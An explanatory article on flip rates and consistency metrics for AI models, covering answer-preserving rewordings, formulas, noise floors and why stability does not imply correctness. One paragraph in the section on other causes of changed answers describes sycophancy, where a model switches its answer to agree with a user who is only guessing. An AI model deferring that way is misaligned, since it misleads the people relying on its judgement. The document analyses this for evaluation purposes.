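# Flip rate and prediction consistency: what stability under input change shows about a model, and why it does not show that the model is right

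## Flips, equivalent inputs and two meanings of reliability

A flip rate measures how often an AI model changes its answer when someone alters the input in a way that should make no difference. Researchers compute flip rates for language models, image classifiers and models that take both images and text, and they often read a low rate as a sign that people can rely on the model.

In a typical flip, a model that answers questions about medical images is shown a chest X-ray and asked "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, collapsing the lung). It answers "no". It is then asked "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" about the same X-ray and answers "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) use this pair as an illustration in *PSF-Med*, a collection of reworded questions about chest X-rays, and they recorded real flips in every model they tested. If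 the two questions mean the same thing, one of the answers must be wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing which. If the model had answered "no" both times, the comparison would not have revealed an error, even if the lung had collapsed.

### The terms, on one X-ray

The *prediction* is the answer the model gives, here "yes" or "no"; for an image classifier it would be a label such as "toucan". *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the correct answers, which someone has to supply first. For chest X-rays, that is usually a radiologist.

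Replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" is an *answer-preserving change*, which alters the input but not the correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied a strict test for this. They kept a paraphrase only if it and the original would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray, since two questions with different meanings can share an answer on one image. They used a language model to judge the pairs, and a second model from a different company agreed with it on 458 of the 500 pairs it checked. Judgements of equivalence can therefore be wrong. Even the pneumothorax pair is open to dispute, because doctors also speak of collapse when part of a lung loses its air without any leak around it. A "yes" to the second question could be a fair answer about that condition, and the flip would then be partly due to the difference in meaning between the questions.

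An *answer-changing edit* can look just as small. Suppose the question becomes "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" If the lung has collapsed, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". A model whose answer changes the same way is consistent, so Sadanandan and Behzadan leave such pairs out of their count. Keeping the question but switching to another patient's X-ray can also change the correct answer.

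A *flip* is a change in the model's answer between two versions of an input that have the same correct answer. The *flip rate* is the share of questions, or of comparisons between versions, that show a flip, and a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which. *Stability*, or consistency, is the absence of flips under a stated set of changes that preserve the correct answer. How stable a model appears depends on which changes are tested. In the chest X-ray tests, replacing a term with a synonym caused far fewer flips than rephrasing "Is there X?" as "Can X be identified?".

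*Evidence* is the part of the input that should decide the answer. Here it is the X-ray, since the wording only determines what the question is. The definition of a flip doesn't involve the X-ray, so a model that gave the same answer to both wordings without using it would count as stable.

### Why compare a model with itself

Measuring a model's accuracy on ten thousand new X-rays requires someone qualified to read them all. Counting flips requires only rewording each question and running the model again, because it compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the correct answers. This saves labor, which explains much of the measure's appeal, and software engineers sought the same saving long before.

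Software testers call a source of correct answers a *test oracle*, and many programs do not have one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) consider a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that the route exists but very hard to check that no shorter one does. If traffic can run both ways along every link, however, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program in both directions and, if the distances differ, conclude without an oracle that the program has a fault. This test does not work with one-way links, so here too someone has to know the subject well enough to say which changes preserve the answer. For a program that solves systems of linear equations, the paper proposes swapping two of the equations, which does not change the solution.

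Chen and colleagues intended the method for finding faults. They assumed that a program contains errors even when its output looks correct, and they chose each new input with a particular mistake in mind. One of their examples is a search routine that wrongly skips the entry just after the midpoint of a sorted list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place but misses the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40.

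They recognized that a program could pass and still be wrong. Discussing program checkers, a related idea in which one program verifies another's output, they wrote that a rejected output is certainly wrong but an accepted one may be wrong too. They expected that reversing the route would "most likely" expose a fault, because the faulty step would probably go wrong differently in the other direction. The test would miss a fault that produced the same wrong distance both ways.

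Two decades later, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made a similar comparison for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built two test sets from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In ImageNet-C, fog, blur or noise degrades the photographs, and a prediction counts as good if it matches the true label. In ImageNet-P, each photograph becomes a sequence of more than thirty barely different frames, for instance sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and a prediction counts as good if it matches the model's own prediction on another frame, regardless of the true label. They describe what ImageNet-P measures as the classifier's "prediction stability, reliability, or consistency", as if the words were interchangeable, although they also remark that their two kinds of robustness track distinct concepts.

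In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing text models. They credit metamorphic tests as their inspiration. An *invariance test* in CheckList makes a change that preserves the right answer and checks that the prediction stays the same. For example, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. A *directional test* makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet, for instance, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests work on unlabelled text.

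The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment model passed all the simple labelled tests on names but failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that switched one location for another. The commercial models also passed some basic fairness tests on sentences that should be classified as neutral, such as "I am a black woman". The shorter version of the paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2021), cautions that the models may still be unfair, but not unfair enough to fail tests this simple.

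### Repeatable, and dependably right

Some of the confusion over what a low flip rate shows comes from the word "reliable", which has two established meanings. In psychological testing, a reliable test gives much the same score when the same person takes it again under the same conditions. Whether it measures what it is meant to measure is a separate question, which psychologists call validity. In engineering, a reliable system must also work as required, so a brake that fails every time is not reliable. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, defines reliability, following an international standard, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. It calls reliability a goal for the overall correctness of a system, and defines accuracy separately as closeness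 to the true values.

A carpenter has a ruler that always reads two centimetres short, so she measures an 80-centimetre table as 78. The reading is still 78 when she repeats it the next day, when she measures from the other end, and when a colleague uses the ruler. In the psychologist's sense, these readings are perfectly reliable. She could find the error by measuring one object of known length, but not by repeating these measurements.

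Ribeiro and colleagues found something similar when they tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping the order of the questions changed the model's answer in only 4.4% of cases. But on pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", it wrongly treated the questions as duplicates 98% of the time. The low flip rate alone would not have revealed these errors. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they don't show how many of the stable answers were wrong.

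Official definitions sometimes combine the two meanings. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in a Bureau of Indian Standards document, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This covers both the consistency that psychologists mean by reliability and the intended behaviour that engineers mean by it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately use the repeatable sense for one of their measures. They study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36. The aim is to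 measure reliability separately from raw accuracy. This has some merit, since people can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks more easily than around one that fails at random. Their overall score also includes robustness and the agent's confidence, both of which they check against actual success. But readers will misread the consistency score if they take "reliability" to mean that the agent works, as it does when people call brakes reliable.

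"Consistency" is also ambiguous. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), who introduced the *BECEL* benchmark for language models, found little consensus on its definition and sorted the existing uses into semantic, logical and factual consistency. Semantic consistency means making the same decision on texts with the same meaning, so it measures stability under paraphrase. Logical consistency means avoiding contradiction, which sometimes requires the answer to change. For example, a model that completes "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word is logically inconsistent. Logical consistency also covers rules such as symmetry, where swapping two texts should not affect whether they match. Factual consistency means agreement with known facts or with a given text, which is close to plain correctness. Calling a model "consistent" therefore tells readers very little unless they also know which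 kind was tested.

### Other reasons why an answer changes

A flip is a change of answer after a change of input, but answers can also change when the input stays the same. The X-ray model may give two different answers to the same image and exactly the same question, because many models choose their words partly at random. The share of answers that change on an exact rerun is the *noise floor*, and a flip rate under rewording must exceed it before the flips can be attributed to the wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the models on their own machines at a setting that always takes the most probable next word, which removes most of this noise.

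*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separates the two causes, putting repeated runs of one task under "consistency" and paraphrases under "robustness". Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction, so they count rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan" under robustness. They measure robustness by comparing accuracy before and after the rewording. This differs from a flip rate because the two accuracies can match even when many individual answers have changed, as long as equal numbers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Published labels can be misleading. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the developers of CheXOne, another chest X-ray model, report high "self-consistency" based only on repeated sampling, with no rewording.

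Retraining changes the model but not the input. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each type of model 100 times and measured how often two of the resulting versions disagreed about whether a patient's risk was high enough to act on, which they call the empirical decision flip rate. In their simulations with 5,000 training cases, every type of model was 74.0% or 74.1% accurate. Yet across their experiments, predictions for individual patients varied much more between versions of a neural network than between versions of a logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. A hospital using only one of these networks would not see this variation, because a single trained network always gives the same answer for the same patient record.

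A change of answer after a user objects is harder to classify. Suppose the X-ray model answers "no", the user writes "Are you sure? I think I can see one", and the model switches to "yes". The image is the same, so the correct answer is too, and the switch counts as a flip if the definition is read literally. But an objection carries information that a paraphrase does not. A radiologist's opinion deserves some weight, whereas switching to agree with a user who is guessing is mere deference, which researchers call sycophancy. Rewording a question doesn't put this pressure on a model, so a low flip rate under paraphrase doesn't show how the model will respond when users object.

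Finally, some researchers use "flip rate" for changes in an explanation. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the words of a text one at a time to find the word that most affected the model's prediction. They then altered the text with typos, deletions, reordering and similar changes, and counted how often a different word had the most effect. For BERT, this happened in 47.5% of cases. It also happened in 47.1% of the cases where the predicted label stayed the same, none of which would count as flips if only changed answers were counted.

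## How flip rates are computed

Computing a flip rate takes six steps: choose the questions, write changed versions of each, check that every version keeps the correct answer, run the model, extract an answer from each output, and count the flips. Decisions made in the first five steps can change the result as much as the counting method can.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, applied these steps to almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six widely used tests of science, reading and common sense. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote five paraphrases of each question under instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. The answer options stayed in their original order, so only the wording of the question varied. The researchers gave all six versions to 34 models, told each model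 to reply with the number of an option, and always took the most probable reply. On average, a model's answers differed across the six versions for roughly 15–30% of the questions, depending on the test.

For *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (2024), Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger chose 1,000 short reasoning problems, such as whether the sentence "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it more or less likely that a woman is getting a strike. Crowd workers rewrote the key sentences in an interface that showed how many words they had reused, to encourage variety. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase, which left 7,782. The researchers chose the problems to range from easy to hard and from low to high model confidence. Because that mix differs from an ordinary test set, they also reported results reweighted to match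 one.

### One question, four versions

Suppose we ask the X-ray model the pneumothorax question in its original wording and in three paraphrases, and it answers "no", "no", "no" and "yes". We can compute its flip rate in at least three reasonable ways.

The *flip rate against the original* compares each paraphrase with the original wording. With V versions in total, it is:

(number of paraphrases whose answer differs from the original's) / (V − 1)

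The *any-flip rate* scores an item 1 if the model gives at least two different answers across the item's versions, and 0 if it gives the same answer to all of them.

*Pairwise disagreement* is the share of all possible pairs of versions whose answers differ. The easiest way to compute it is through its complement, observed agreement. If n(c) is the number of versions that received answer c, the observed agreement on the item is:

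P = [sum over all answers c of n(c) × (n(c) − 1)] / [V × (V − 1)]

Here three versions received "no" and one received "yes", so P = (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 1/2, and pairwise disagreement is also 1/2. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to flip less, uses P as its measure of consistency. For a whole test, each of the three measures is usually averaged over the items.

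| Answers, original first | Against the original | Any flip | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no, no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no, no, no, yes | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| yes, no, no, no | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| no, no, yes, yes | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The second and third rows contain the same answers, three of one kind and one of the other. Comparison with the original gives 1/3 if a paraphrase is the odd one out and 1 if the original is. Treating the original differently makes sense when its wording has a special status, for example because a hospital has already built it into its software, but often it is only the wording someone wrote first. If each of the four versions is treated as the original in turn, the four results average 1/2, which is the pairwise disagreement.

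Papers give these measures different names. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the any-flip rate the "question-level" flip rate and also defines a "pair-level" flip rate, which compares each paraphrase with the original. If a question has four paraphrases and the answer flips on one of them, the question contributes 100% to the question-level rate and 25% to the pair-level rate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress on its task. Its "score crossing rate" is the share of robot runs whose scores indicate failure under one wording of the goal and success under another, and its "flip rate" compares each paraphrase with a reference wording.

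*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls the any-flip rate a "non-determinism rate", although it measures changes in the answer across paraphrases, not identical reruns. The paper also defines a mismatch rate, which compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across the paraphrases. In the X-ray example, this gives 0 if only one paraphrase gets a different answer, because the other two still form the majority, and 1 if only the original wording does.

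All of these measures record only whether the answer changed, so they miss cases where a model barely kept its answer. For yes-or-no questions, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* also computes a margin, the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", and averages how far it moves between the original and the paraphrase. A model that drops from 99% to 51% sure of "yes" hasn't flipped, but its margin has changed a lot. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against using probabilities for their image tests because probabilities from different models do not mean the same thing.

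The flip rate also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that picks at random disagrees with itself on half of all pairs when there are two options and on three quarters when there are four. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa correct for chance agreement, but Hejabi and colleagues left out Fleiss' kappa because it can behave oddly when one answer is much more common than the others. They also warn that a model that gives the same answer to everything would score perfectly on observed agreement, so they report task performance alongside it.

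### More versions, more flips

The any-flip rate tends to rise as researchers add versions, even if the model stays exactly the same. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question the model answers "no" to 90% of all possible wordings and "yes" to the rest, and that a researcher draws V wordings at random. The answers are all the same with probability 0.9^V + 0.1^V, so the chance of at least one flip is:

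1 − 0.9^V − 0.1^V

If a model labels each version of an input independently, choosing one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that the versions don't all get the same label is 18% with two versions, 34% with four, 47% with six and 69% with eleven. The expected share of pairs that disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% for any number of versions. Adding versions makes the estimate of that share more precise.

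Lunardi and colleagues observed this growth when each additional paraphrase lowered the share of questions on which the models gave a single answer. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same curves. The growth is limited because a question that the model answers identically in every wording never adds a flip. But any-flip rates from a study with three versions and a study with ten are not comparable, even if both used the same questions and model.

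A developer who wants to know how many questions are vulnerable to an unlucky wording may still care more about the any-flip rate than about the average pairwise flip rate. The any-flip rate has to be reported with the number of versions.

### Flips between neighbouring frames

Paraphrases have no natural order, but the frames of a moving picture do. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compared each frame with the one before it. With m sequences of n frames each, their *flip probability* is:

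FP = (number of frames whose label differs from the previous frame's) / [m × (n − 1)]

For noise sequences, they instead compared every later frame with the first. The first frame is the clean photograph and each later frame is the same photograph with slight noise, so the order of the later frames is arbitrary.

The flip rate can depend heavily on which frames are compared. If a classifier labels the first 15 frames of a 31-frame sequence "toucan" and the remaining 16 "pelican", comparing neighbours gives one flip in 30 comparisons, or 3%, while comparing every frame with the first gives 16 in 30, or 53%. If instead the label changes for only a single frame in the middle, comparing neighbours gives two flips and comparing with the first frame gives one. The flip rate between neighbours can therefore be low even when the label changes early and never changes back.

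Some types of change cause more flips than others in almost any classifier, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's flip probability for each type by that of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. They call this ratio the *flip rate*. The *mean flip rate* is the average of these ratios over the ten types of change. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, so that AlexNet scores 100.

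Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, reported a mean flip rate of 46.1 for a classifier trained only on ImageNet. A classifier with the same architecture that was first trained on about a billion Instagram images scored 38.8, and the largest of the Instagram-trained classifiers scored 27.8. A score of 27.8 means that, averaged over the types of change, the classifier flipped a little over a quarter as often as AlexNet, not that 27.8% of frames flipped.

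Averaging ratios also gives every type of change equal weight, however rarely it causes flips. Suppose a classifier flips on 10% of blurred frames and AlexNet flips on 20%, while both flip on 1% of brightened frames. The ratios of the classifier's flip rates to AlexNet's are 50% and 100%, so its mean flip rate is 75%. But if there are equally many frames of each kind, it flips only about half as often as AlexNet overall.

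### Comparing right and wrong

Srikanth and colleagues measure something slightly different, which they call *paraphrastic consistency*. It is the probability that a model's answers to two paraphrases of a problem are both correct or both incorrect. If θ is the share of a problem's versions that the model gets right, then:

PC = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ × (1 − θ)]

When there are only two possible answers, two predictions that are both right or both wrong must be the same, but with more options, two wrong predictions can differ. Suppose the correct option is A and the model answers B, C, B and D to four versions. Five of the six pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement is 5/6, but paraphrastic consistency is 1 because all four answers are wrong. Paraphrastic consistency also requires the correct answers, whereas the main advantage of flip rates is that they can be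 computed without them.

Squaring θ understates disagreement because it includes pairs that match a version with itself, and these always agree. In the X-ray example, if "no" is correct, θ is 3/4 and the item's PC is 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. That implies a disagreement of 3/8, whereas the pairwise formula gave 1/2. The gap shrinks as the number of versions grows, but with four versions it is large enough to distort a comparison between two papers.

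With PC, the researchers can separate errors that depend on wording from errors that do not. They describe three models that each get 80% of all versions right. The first gets every version of a problem right or every version wrong, so its PC is 1 and rewording explains none of its errors. The second gets four out of five versions right on every problem, so its PC is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The third has a PC between these two values. The lowest possible PC at 80% accuracy is 0.68, and the minimum for accuracy A is 1 − 2 × A × (1 − A).

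At 95% accuracy, the minimum PC is already 0.905. A PC of about 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows the model's accuracy. RoBERTa, the most accurate model the researchers tested, reached that PC after the reweighting. To account for accuracy, the researchers split the variance of correctness, A × (1 − A), into variance between versions of the same problem and variance between problems. Wording accounts for (1 − PC) / [2 × A × (1 − A)] of the total. For a model with 80% accuracy and a PC of 0.9, that share is 0.1 / 0.32, or 31%.

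### Paraphrases that change too much or too little

All these formulas assume that the versions have the same correct answer. If a paraphrase changes the meaning enough to change that answer, the formulas count a flip even when the model answers both versions correctly.

Srikanth and colleagues accepted a paraphrase if it kept the correct answer, fit the situation and contradicted nothing in the rest of the problem, even if its meaning was not exactly the same. One problem asks whether a man at a grocery checkout is smiling. They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", since both make a smile more likely. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a much stricter rule for X-ray questions, requiring both wordings to have the same answer for every possible image. Under either rule, if the checkers judged correctly, a flip on a yes-or-no question means the model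 got one of the wordings wrong. To test how reliably people judge paraphrases, Srikanth and colleagues had four people label the same 100 as valid or not. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They also tried to automate the check with language models but found the models too strict.

Lunardi and colleagues had more than 260,000 paraphrases, too many to read, so they relied on indirect evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning. As paraphrases are added, in either order, steadily fewer questions get a single answer, which they argue suggests that the meaning was kept. This is weak support, because paraphrases that changed the meaning would also produce additional answers. They also note that the models were equally accurate, at 54% on average, on the first and last paraphrase of each question, but this would be true if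 both had lost the meaning equally often. Some of their 15–30% may therefore come from bad paraphrases, and the researchers call for manual checks.

Spurious flips, caused by paraphrases that change a question's meaning, distort the flip rate more when there are few real flips. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model whose flip rate fell from 74% to 13% (114 of 861 predictions) after further training. Ten of those 114 flips came from paraphrases that changed the clinical question or reversed its yes-or-no sense. Ten spurious flips would have little effect on the flip rate of a model that flips hundreds of times, but they would be half the total for a model with only 20 flips. Evaluators therefore have to check paraphrases more carefully as a model becomes more stable.

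A change can also be too weak to test anything. A filter that leaves a photograph unchanged will produce a flip rate of zero in any deterministic classifier. Mild paraphrases are a less obvious case. Srikanth and colleagues had two language models write a further 7,295 valid paraphrases of the same problems, and RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in words and grammar. They also scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (64 against 74 on one dataset), so people may have written harder tests or strayed further from the original meaning. Harder tests are the more likely explanation because the same researcher validated both sets, but the study's loose definition of a paraphrase leaves some room for the other. Most recent studies use paraphrases written by models,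 so their flip rates may be too low.

### Answers that go missing

An evaluator has to extract an answer from the language model's text before counting flips. When the options are shuffled, "B" may stand for a different option, so the count has to compare the options themselves, not their letters. Sometimes the text contains no usable answer.

Maiti and Chowdhury ran into this problem on an easy task in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026). Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a strict format for structured data. The researchers wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases. Software could extract JSON from 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the base prompt, but from only 31.2% of its replies to one of the paraphrases. One of the failed replies named the right category but left out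 the brackets around a list. A program that required extractable JSON would have discarded about seven in ten of the comparisons between these two prompts. When Maiti and Chowdhury also searched the broken replies for a category name, the two prompts agreed on 94.1% of the news items.

Dropping missing answers can lead to the opposite conclusion from counting them as disagreements. If 40 of 100 questions have no readable answer to one of the two versions and 6 of the other 60 flip, the flip rate is 10% when the analyst drops the 40 and 46% when the analyst counts them as changes. In Maiti and Chowdhury's study, Olmo-3-7B's answers matched its own base-prompt answers on only 20–35% of items, which they take as a sign that its category decisions were unstable. But Olmo-3 produced extractable JSON for only 38% of items even with the base prompt, so many of these disagreements may be missing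 categories rather than changed ones.

### Answers that change anyway

Maiti and Chowdhury also measured the noise floor. They ran every prompt three times with a little randomness in the model's choice of words, and counted how often all three runs of the base prompt gave the same category. They then compared the base prompt with each paraphrase and considered this agreement rate when interpreting the differences.

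The two figures are not quite alike, because one requires three runs to agree and the other only two. They can be brought onto the same scale. Whenever three runs do not all agree, at least two of the three pairs among them differ. So if the runs fail to agree on a share u of the items, the disagreement between two runs lies between two thirds of u and u. For four of the models this gives:

| Model | Base prompt against each paraphrase | Base prompt against itself |
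|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.3%, 8.1%, 6.1% | 8.1–12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.2%, 7.2%, 9.2% | 3.2–4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9%, 4.6%, 4.7% | 1.5–2.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.3%, 4.9%, 4.7% | 4.1–6.2% |

Rewording clearly affected the categories that Mistral and Qwen chose, though by only a few percentage points. Only one of the three paraphrases caused more disagreement than a rerun for Llama, and none did for Falcon, so all of Falcon's apparent flips could be random. Under some paraphrases, the share of valid JSON from Llama and Qwen also collapsed, changing far more than it did between reruns.

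A noise floor applies only to one model in one setup, so an average over models can mislead. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of results changed between two identical runs of 14 models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 on what works out to 294 questions, or 11%. A flip rate of 8% would therefore be above the noise floor for Gemini but below it for DeepSeek. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found lower rates on tasks where models call software tools, with 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of instances ever switching between right and wrong on identical reruns. Altering the tasks produced more variation than rerunning them. According to the paper, a small pilot can show that there is noise but cannot measure it precisely.

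Some outputs are lists, with no single answer to compare. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) studies models that search the web and recommend products. To find the noise floor, it runs each of 50 prompts 30 times on each of four model setups, all within a day. It then measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries across both.

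Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate gives only a rough estimate of the effect of wording, because a random change can cancel a change caused by the wording and leave the answer unchanged. Reporting both figures, computed in the same way, is safer.

### Flips that cancel out

A flip rate and a change in accuracy can make the same experiment look very different. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that find things on a computer screen. Each model received a screenshot and an instruction such as "Click on 'Submit' button" and had to point to the right place. The researchers then altered the page and gave the same instruction again. In one test they changed the visual style and shuffled the buttons, and in another they zoomed the page out to 70%. They checked every page by hand and kept only those where the target was still correct and unambiguous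 in every variant.

A flip was a hit that became a miss or a miss that became a hit, so two misses in different places did not count. Each test covered 390 screens in twelve combinations of model, instruction type and reasoning mode, for a total of 4,680 comparisons.

| Change to the page | Flips | Hit to miss | Miss to hit | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 698 (14.9%) | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
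| 70% zoom | 726 (15.5%) | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |

The two flip rates are nearly the same, so they don't show that zooming out reduced accuracy about four times as much as the new style did. The net loss in accuracy is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of flip, divided by the number of comparisons, so it can never be larger than the flip rate but can be far smaller. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the new style hardly affected the models, even though it changed the outcome in one comparison out of seven.

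Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a loss was more than chance. The test ignores cases that did not change and compares the number of flips in each direction. With b flips for the worse and c for the better, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The loss was significant in nine of the twelve combinations for zoom but in only one for style. The researchers conclude that the new style caused no detectable net change. The pooled counts for style are less clear, since 378 flips against 320 gives a value of 4.7, just over the threshold. But the same 390 screens recur in all twelve combinations, so the pooled flips are not independent and the test overstates their significance. For zoom the pooled value is 81, which leaves little doubt that there was a net loss.

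When questions are reworded, flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out in the score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rephrasing an English multiple-choice test turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right. These 251 flips lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

An accurate model has few wrong answers to correct, so equal numbers of flips in each direction can be a small share of its correct answers but a large share of its wrong ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* therefore calculates separately how often a correct answer becomes wrong and how often a wrong one becomes correct. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and 45 answers flip each way, its accuracy stays at 90%, but it has lost 5% of its correct answers and corrected 45% of its wrong ones.

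## Systematic errors produce no flips

A low flip rate shows only that a model's answers are repeatable, and repeatable answers can be wrong. People who treat it as evidence of accuracy usually first conclude that the model is reliable because its answers rarely change when someone rewords the question, and then that its answers are probably right because the model is reliable. Each step sounds fine by itself, but the first uses "reliable" to mean repeatable, as psychologists do, while the second needs it to mean dependably right, as engineers do.

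The argument fails even if "reliable" keeps one meaning throughout. If the word means repeatable, the first step holds but the second fails, as the carpenter's short ruler shows. If it means dependably right, the second step holds, but the first assumes the argument's conclusion, that answers are right because they don't change.

Srikanth and colleagues use "reliability" in the psychologist's sense when they describe paraphrastic consistency as a measure of it, since repeated errors also raise consistency. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* comes closer to the two-step argument. It describes a method that asks a model the same question several times and compares the meanings of the answers. The review calls an answer "more trustworthy" when the responses agree, and it recommends the method as a safety gate for clinical work. Consistent answers may be right more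 often than inconsistent ones. But a hospital that uses the gate needs to know how often consistent answers are wrong, and "more trustworthy" doesn't give that rate.

Agreement is persuasive because in ordinary life it often comes from separate sources. Suppose two radiologists each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. Asking one model a question in two wordings is more like asking one radiologist twice. Suppose the model is also right 80% of the time, but all its mistakes come from things it has learned wrongly, so it repeats each mistake in any wording. Its two answers will always agree, and they will be right 80% of the time, the same as one answer alone. *Systematic errors* are errors like these, which recur in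 the same direction whenever someone asks the same question.

### What flips imply about error

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied how models respond when the options of a multiple-choice question are reordered, and sorted the questions into three kinds. On a *stable-correct* question the model picks the right option in every order, on a *stable-wrong* question it picks the same wrong option in every order, and on a *flipping* question its choice varies. The same sorting works for paraphrases. The any-flip rate is the share of flipping questions and does not measure how the rest divide between stable-correct and stable-wrong. Most of a model's errors may be on stable-wrong questions.

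Flips do set a minimum for the error rate. Two different answers to one question cannot both be right, so every pair of versions that disagree contains at least one wrong answer. If 10% of all pairs disagree, the pairs contain on average at least 0.1 wrong answers each, and since a pair has two answers, at least 5% of answers are wrong. In general:

error rate ≥ pairwise disagreement / 2

For yes-or-no questions the missing part is easy to state. A pair that disagrees contains exactly one wrong answer, and a pair that agrees contains none or two, so:

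error rate = pairwise disagreement / 2 + share of pairs in which both answers are wrong

The evaluator can observe the first term without knowing any correct answers. Systematic errors fall into the second, which needs them.

A similar argument works for the any-flip rate. With n versions of each question, every flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its n answers. The share of flipping questions therefore cannot exceed n times the error rate:

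any-flip rate ≤ n × error rate

Ok and colleagues derive this limit for option orders. If a model is 90% accurate on four-option questions that each appear in four orders, at most 40% of the questions can flip. Conversely, a model that flips on 40% of such questions must get at least 10% of its answers wrong.

The evaluator can often prove a higher minimum error than either formula gives. If the four versions of a question received "no", "no", "yes" and "yes", the any-flip formula gives a minimum error of 1/4 and the pairwise formula gives 1/3. But two of the four answers are wrong whichever answer is right, so the true minimum is 1/2. For any number of versions and options, the error on a question is lowest if the model's most common answer is right. The minimum error is therefore the share of versions that received any other answer. Averaging this share over the questions gives the highest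 minimum that can be proved from the outputs alone.

None of these formulas sets a maximum error rate below 100%, however few flips there are. A model that gave the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question, in every wording, would have a flip rate of zero and an error rate of 100%. With two wordings per question, a flip rate of F is compatible with any error rate from F/2 to 1 − F/2, so the range of possible error rates widens as the flip rate falls. A model that flips on every question must be wrong exactly half the time. One that flips on 20% of questions has an error rate between 10% and 90%, and one that never flips could have any error rate.

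The minimums also require that all the versions share one correct answer. Otherwise, a flip may not involve an error, as with the ambiguous "collapsed lung". The minimums apply to the error rate across all the versions together. If a hospital uses only the original wording, the model could be right every time on that wording and wrong only on the paraphrases.

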